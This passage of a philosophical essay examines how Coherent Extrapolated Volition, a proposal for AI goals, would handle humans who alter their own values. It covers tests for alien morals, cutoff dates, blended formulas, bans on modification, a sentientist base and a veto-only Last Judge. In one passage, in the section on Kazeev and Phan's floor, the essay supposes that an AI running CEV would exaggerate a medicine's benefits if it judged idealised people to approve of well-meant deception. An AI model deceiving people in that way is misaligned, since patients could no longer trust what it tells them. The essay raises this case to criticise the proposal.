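All five tests require somebody to test. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden argues that we can't judge posthuman lives in advance because we have no reliable way to predict how strange they could be. By posthumans he means descendants of humans, or of human technology, who have become independent of the whole system of people and machines that we live in. He thinks we could evaluate their lives only by creating some posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves.

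Davidson's argument suggests that if posthumans had beliefs and desires at all, we would have to be able to interpret them, which would limit how strange they could be. Roden rejects this because he doesn't think we are entitled to assume that humans could interpret every possible agent. But if he is right, creating posthumans would not necessarily let us judge them, because they might be so strange that we still couldn't recognise their values.

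Roden's argument is also weaker for modifications whose effects we can describe. We can predict something about how people without sympathy would treat the injured before creating any such people, because we know what sympathy does and some people already have very little of it. His argument is strongest for new emotions and for combinations of changes that nobody has tried.

Creating people to find out would be a poor experiment. They would have lives and interests of their own, so nobody could simply end the experiment if the result was bad. If we changed ourselves instead, we would judge the outcome with altered minds, like Fred's descendants when they look back on him. If we can't judge such lives beforehand, we could reasonably conclude that we should be slow to create them. Yudkowsky's advice for humanity's distant future is to "take it sloooow".

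### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if alien morals were rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a modified group of 10,000 people have alien morals, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 90 of the 100 people with alien morals, but also 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are correct.

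The testers could flag only people who failed two tests. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only about 25 of the 495 false ones. But the mistakes would probably be related, since an unusually stubborn man might resist persuasion and also reject everyone else's values. If the second test repeated 40 per cent of the first one's false alarms, 198 would remain.

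| Situation in a group of 10,000 | People with alien morals flagged | Others flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent alien, one test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 per cent alien, two tests with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 1 per cent alien, two tests that share many mistakes | 81 | 198 | 29% |
| 50 per cent alien, one test | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The last row shows why it is so useful to know what a modification does. If researchers had good reason to think that an implant gave half its users alien morals, a single test would be correct for 95 per cent of the people it flagged. But if they tested everyone who had ever had any implant, nearly all the people flagged might be false positives.

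Finding out whether a group contains any people with alien morals is easier than identifying them. If nobody in the group had alien morals, the test would flag about 500 of the 10,000 people, give or take about 22 by chance. If 1 per cent did, it would flag about 585, which is far too many to be chance. But this works only if the testers know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were 5.9 per cent instead of 5, the test would flag about 590 people even in a group where nobody had alien morals.

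Nobody knows the error rates of these tests. To measure how many alien moralities a test catches, researchers would need confirmed examples, and there aren't any. They could more easily estimate the false alarm rate by running the tests on baseline humans from very different cultures. A test that often flagged the moralities of Fijian villagers or vegetarians as alien would need more work.

### What testers could do before the AI runs

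Researchers could already check ancestry from records and give people questionnaires. They could also reconstruct a recent series of modifications, particularly if the people involved were still alive and had kept notes. They could run only short tests of persuasion and endorsement, such as a year of discussions or an exchange of visits. These might show that an apparent conflict was a misunderstanding. They couldn't show that a conflict was permanent, because someone might later think of an argument that resolves it.

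The full versions need the extrapolation itself, since only the AI could estimate what both sides would think after centuries of learning and talking. This is a problem if the programmers want to know about alien morals before they trust the AI's output. Yudkowsky's general safety rule is not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. Programmers could perhaps test the AI on predictions that people can check, such as what a patient with a brain stimulator will think of his behaviour after doctors turn the current off. Success would be encouraging, but CEV needs predictions that cover a much longer period.

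Until then, any verdict would have to rest on several kinds of evidence that could fail for different reasons. The case that the morality of Fred's descendants is alien would be strong if researchers knew that the edited genes had reduced the descendants' capacity for sympathy, and if the descendants' answers and behaviour both lay well outside the range of every known society. It would be stronger still if years of discussion had settled all the factual disputes without bringing the groups any closer, and if well-informed relatives from before the edits rejected the result while the descendants refused to reverse it.

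Neither ancestry alone nor baseline humans' horror should count for much. Even with all the other evidence, the researchers would have shown only that the two moralities were alien to each other, since Fred's descendants could run the same tests and get the same result about us. The researchers couldn't use any of these tests to decide which morality should give way.

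## What could be done before the extrapolation is run

Even if no test can settle whose morality should give way, people could try to prevent the conflict or decide beforehand how the AI should handle it. They could choose whose minds the AI starts from, control how people change themselves, or limit what the AI may do with the result of the extrapolation.

### Starting from an earlier population

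The most direct protection is to fix the extrapolation base at an early date. Suppose governments choose 1 January 2030 as the cutoff, and somebody starts the AI in 2130. The AI would extrapolate the people alive on the cutoff date, when hardly anyone had edited genes. The base would include Fred but not his indifferent descendants, so they couldn't outvote him however many there were. An upload would also gain no votes by copying himself.

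The main practical problem is lost information. By 2130 nearly everyone from 2030 would be dead, and CEV is supposed to use a detailed model of each mind. Fred's letters and DNA might show what he thought about strangers, but not how fifty more years of thought would have changed his opinion. His volition would have a large spread, and the AI is supposed to wait when spread is large. A complete brain scan might solve this, but nobody can make one yet. The AI could also try to work out what living people would be like without their modifications. That might work for a man with a removable implant, but Fred's great-grandchildren, who inherited edited genes, never had unmodified minds to recover.

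A fixed base also seems unfair to the people of 2130, who would live with the result and have no say in it. When discussing whether programmers should inspect the outcome, Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. A fixed base gives the past more than a veto, because the AI would also take its positive aims from dead people. One participant in a LessWrong discussion thought that modern Westerners would probably hate the extrapolated volition of Europeans alive in 1300.

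Another participant replied that a good extrapolation would bring people from any period to much the same conclusions. If that is right, fixing the date does little harm, since the people of 2030 would come to approve of any real moral progress made after them. If it is wrong, the AI will preserve the prejudices of the chosen year. Anyone who wants to fix the date has to believe that extrapolation can make up for differences in history but not for differences in brains. That is reasonable, because medieval Europeans had brains like ours, but it assumes that unmodified humans would converge, which Carlsmith considers an undefended hypothesis.

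Yudkowsky doesn't rule out letting the past bind the future. He guesses that extrapolated humankind might adopt a bill of rights that no later generation could repeal. He only denies that programmers are wise enough to write it.

### Blending old and new volitions

Another forum participant suggested a compromise, in which the AI would act on

C·CEV(0) + (1 − C)·CEV(t)

Here CEV(0) is the extrapolated volition of the people alive at an agreed starting date, and CEV(t) is that of the people alive at a later time *t*. C is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the original volition keeps, and nobody may change C once it is chosen. If C is 1, the AI uses only CEV(0), and if C is 0, it uses only CEV(t).

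Suppose the question is whether people must help injured strangers, and the AI scores each population's answer from −1 (completely against) to +1 (completely in favour). If the people of 2030 score +0.8 and the people of 2130 score −0.6, then with C = 0.5 the result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = +0.1, narrowly in favour of the duty. With C = 0.4, the result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.04, narrowly against it. No fact about either population shows which value of C is right.

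The formula also rewards extreme views. If the people of 2130 used implants to harden their opposition from −0.6 to −1, the result with C = 0.5 would fall from +0.1 to −0.1. Some questions also have no middle answer. People could weaken the duty to help by requiring only that someone call an ambulance, but a child either inherits an edited gene or doesn't. If the later population's volitions didn't cohere at all, that half of the formula would have no input.

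The blend keeps a fixed reference point, which stopped the random walk in the toy model of drift. This works only if the AI always goes back to the original volition. If each generation instead averaged its values with the previous generation's average, the original volition's share would halve each time and fall below 0.1 per cent after ten generations.

### Postponing changes to values

People could also agree not to modify their values until the AI is running. Anyone who waits can still have the modification later, whereas a population that has lost its sympathy may never want it back. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a LessWrong post that proposes an alternative to CEV, Roger Dearnaley similarly argues that an AI guided by human values should be very reluctant to make any irreversible choice that people might regret. A delay would protect everything CEV takes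 from people's minds, and nobody would have to reconstruct the dead or choose a value for C.

The delay would be hardest on people who have good reasons to change. Someone like Fred, who hates Steve, might have to go on hating him for decades for the sake of a project that may never succeed. If nobody ever built the AI, the ban would never end, even though it was meant to be temporary.

Deciding what to ban would also be hard. Citalopram shifted people's judgments about harmful acts in Crockett's experiment, but it also relieves many people's depression. A law against everything that affects values would deprive those people of it. A law against treatments *meant* to change values would allow citalopram, but it would also allow the drug that steadied the surgeon's hands and started his family's drift towards indifference.

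Some people would evade any such ban, since a clinic abroad could fit an implant and pills are easy to smuggle, but it might still work well enough. If one person in a thousand evaded it, a world of 8 billion would have about 8 million modified people, far short of the 7 per cent who could block a mildly popular proposal in the invented vote. Illegal uploads would be more dangerous, because a single upload could copy itself enough times to pass any threshold.

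A narrower rule seems easier to defend. It would delay changes that are heritable or that reduce sympathy or willingness to listen to arguments, but let adults make changes they can reverse. Fred could then take the drug that removes his hatred. Officials would still have to decide which traits matter, and a government could use that power to stop people from acquiring opinions it disliked.

### Changing morals on purpose

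The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu recommend almost the opposite. In their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morals evolved in small groups and are too weak for modern technology. Most people care about those close to them and about the near future, and aren't much more upset by a thousand deaths than by ten. Meanwhile, a few people can kill a great many more and more easily, for example with an engineered virus. Voters in democracies are also reluctant to sacrifice for distant people or later generations. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into drugs and genetic changes that could make people more altruistic and fair, alongside ordinary moral education.

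The philosopher John Harris objects that doing right is worth nothing unless people are free to do wrong, and he expects more from better reasoning than from altered feelings. Persson and Savulescu answer that some people are naturally kinder than others, and that nobody thinks these people are less free. This is a good reply if the treatment only makes people more like those who are naturally kind, but it wouldn't justify a treatment that made cruelty impossible.

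The proposal has a more practical weakness. Even if 99 per cent of 8 billion people accepted a treatment that worked perfectly, 80 million would still be untreated. Would-be mass murderers are unlikely to volunteer, so governments might have to make the treatment compulsory to prevent the disasters that Persson and Savulescu fear. Governments would then be choosing morals for everyone, although their members have the same defects as other people.

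This would be a serious problem for CEV. If officials instilled their own idea of justice in everybody, the AI would later find that idea in almost every mind and treat it as what humankind wants. Yudkowsky similarly objects to programmers telling the AI to find the wisest people by the programmers' own standards, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy." The officials might also be wrong about what counts as an improvement.

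However, a catastrophe could leave nobody to extrapolate. This is a strong reason to look for treatments that prevent mass violence, particularly ones that violent people would be glad of, as Fred would, but a much weaker reason to redesign everybody's morals before the extrapolation is run.

### Who belongs in the base

CEV could instead include more kinds of minds. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would extrapolate the volitions of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. These include animals and any future digital minds that can suffer. A reasonable chance of sentience would be enough to qualify.

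Moret's main argument is an analogy with extrapolating the volition of only men, or of only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. The chief executive might come to care about everyone after enough reflection, but nobody else would want to depend on that. Moret thinks ordinary CEV puts animals and digital minds in the same position as the people excluded, and that factory farming is evidence of how people treat those they leave out. He worries most about suffering on an astronomical scale. Digital minds are easy to copy, and an AI that ignored them could create enormous numbers of them as parts of its own programs, perhaps without detecting that they suffered.

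Under Moret's rule, new beings would join the extrapolation base as soon as they existed. The beings who already exist would decide which minds the AI may create, knowing that the newcomers' wishes will count too. Moret rejects a simpler rule, under which the AI would satisfy whoever existed after it had acted, because the AI could then create trillions of minds with trivial wishes, satisfy them and neglect everyone else.

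Moret's proposal would spare the programmers from defining "human". One LessWrong participant expected this to be harder by the time advanced AI seemed plausible, because people would have modified themselves so much. She mentioned genetically altered people who could no longer have children with anyone else. The proposal would include such people automatically, which would give them some protection against an unmodified majority that wanted to exclude them. But it wouldn't limit value drift, because Fred's descendants would join the base with whatever values their parents had chosen. People could also fill the base with copies before the AI started, although the AI itself couldn't.

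Moret also answers some of Yudkowsky's reasons for counting only present humans. One is that animals' extrapolated volitions might be dangerous, since predators like to hunt. Moret replies that the prey would be in the base too, and that a wish to escape extreme suffering is about as strong as a wish can be. This reply works if the AI weighs wishes by strength, but less well if it only counts how many individuals hold them. Moret also admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel would want if it knew more and thought faster.

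Another reason to extrapolate only humans is simplicity. Moret points out that it would be simpler still to extrapolate one person, and nobody thinks that would be better. He is right that simplicity has no moral value in itself, but every additional kind of mind gives the programmers another chance to make a mistake. Moret himself warns that an AI that valued digital minds might create a great many and then misjudge how they felt, or that an error might reverse its goal, so that it pursued the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. He also worries that trying to include animals could provoke a backlash that left them worse off, so he doesn't claim that people should definitely attempt it.

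Some LessWrong participants defend a human base on the grounds that humans will decide which AI gets built, so it is natural for them to build one that serves humans. But the same argument would allow modified people to leave out baseline humans if they controlled the project.

Yudkowsky offers a better test, in which he imagines members of al-Qaeda who are clever enough to build the AI and cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. So they would advise him to extrapolate beyond his present opinions and include the whole world, and then take the same advice themselves. Baseline programmers who wanted to leave out modified people could ask what they would want a modified team to do, and they would surely want that team to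 include baseline people. The test is less helpful for deciding whether to include squirrels, which can't give or take advice.

### Anchoring the result in human nature

Dearnaley would rather define human values as the preferences that evolution gave humans as a social species than ask the current population. These preferences include both what individuals want for themselves and the sense of fairness that lets them live together. They rank only some outcomes. Almost everyone thinks that killing all humans would be terrible, but people disagree about how to balance individual freedom against group unity, and the definition leaves that choice open.

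Modifying humans couldn't change this anchor, because even if everyone alive in 2130 had lost their sympathy for strangers, evolution would still have given sympathy to their ancestors. The AI would need a good theory of human nature, but not a scan of every dead person's brain. No such theory exists yet, and Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible but untested stories.

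The anchor might also hold people to the wrong values. One of the post's readers objected that humans evolved to favour their own tribe and to seek dominance, and that concern for all of humankind is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley accepts that some evolved values no longer suit us. People like sugar and fat because these were once scarce, and now eat so much of them that they become ill. To decide what to do about this, he would have the AI work out what people would say if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved". So he still needs a version of CEV, though perhaps one that extrapolates only a limited distance.

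It is unclear how the proposal would treat people with edited genes. Dearnaley thinks that evolved minds deserve moral weight but constructed ones, such as AI systems, don't. He counts an upload as evolved, and says that editing its motives to make it serve others would be brainwashing it into slavery. A child with designed genes is partly evolved and partly constructed. The AI could care for the child's evolved needs and ignore a designed indifference, but by the same rule it would ignore a designed increase in kindness.

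### A floor that opinion can't move

The minimum standards that Kazeev and Phan favour don't depend on human nature either. Their AI aims at competence, which means solving the user's problem, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not break these limits to get a better result. For example, a patient might take a medicine more reliably if the AI exaggerated its benefits. The AI may choose its emphasis carefully, as an honest doctor would, but it may not exaggerate. If nothing honest will work, it can decline to help. An AI running CEV would exaggerate if it concluded that idealised people approved of well-meant deception.

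One objection is that these standards are Western values. Kazeev and Phan admit that they write from within a tradition, but answer that each standard can be measured independently of anyone's preferences. Accuracy, for instance, is measured against the facts, and competence against outcomes. If the whole population changed its mind about honesty, the AI's standard would stay the same. They add that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal.

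That last point is also the floor's weakness, because standards that serve almost any goal can't be used to judge which goals are good. Fred's descendants could be accurate, honest and law-abiding and still leave a stranger bleeding in the road. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, not that every law is just, so a modified majority could lawfully repeal the duty to help. The floor would stop the AI from lying to baseline humans, but it wouldn't preserve sympathy.

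### A judge who can only say no

Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acts irrevocably. The judge couldn't ask for improvements, because someone who could keep demanding revisions would end up deciding humankind's future alone.

A Last Judge would need no theory of human nature and could catch any disaster that was obvious to a decent person. It would have difficulty with outcomes that only look bad. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't want the al-Qaeda programmers to find out that extrapolated humankind had become atheist, because they would be tempted to interfere. A judge might also see weeping parents whose infants had grown into something strange, along with a learned argument that this was right. Yudkowsky expects he would get some of these cases wrong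 himself.

Modification makes it harder to choose the judge. One of Fred's descendants might see injured strangers in the road and notice nothing wrong, while a baseline judge might reject a good future because its inhabitants were odd. Programmers could require both judges to approve. That would protect both groups, but if each judge independently rejected one good outcome in five, together they would reject 36 per cent of good outcomes.

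Yudkowsky thinks a "no" would leave humankind no worse off, though that assumes nobody else is about to build a more dangerous AI. The programmers could then try another base, such as an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three attempts, since anyone who keeps trying until they like the answer is choosing the answer themselves. Using a generic human would avoid the problem of alien morals by leaving out every actual person, but somebody would have to decide what "generic" meant.

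### Whether modification could come first

How urgent this is depends on whether people could change their morals before anyone runs CEV. Existing technology is a long way from that. Surgeons fit brain implants to treat illness or restore lost abilities, and the embryo editing that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 was meant to protect twin girls from HIV. Embryo selection only lets parents choose among embryos they already have. Heritable changes are also slow. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a more demanding definition and reported a median expert estimate of 2050, assuming that such AI arrives this century. A child born with edited genes in 2027 would be about five by the earlier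 date and 23 by the later one, so both dates are too soon for ten generations of drift. Drugs and implants could change adults sooner, but none can yet give someone a chosen set of morals.

General AI will probably come before widespread moral modification, but CEV may not. Arbital recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, and the builders of the first general AI may not have that confidence. Years or decades could pass before anyone dared to run CEV, and AI could speed up brain science and genetics in the meantime. Modification could most plausibly overtake CEV during that interval, so rules about heritable changes and detailed records of what unmodified people value would be most useful if they existed before the first general AI was built.
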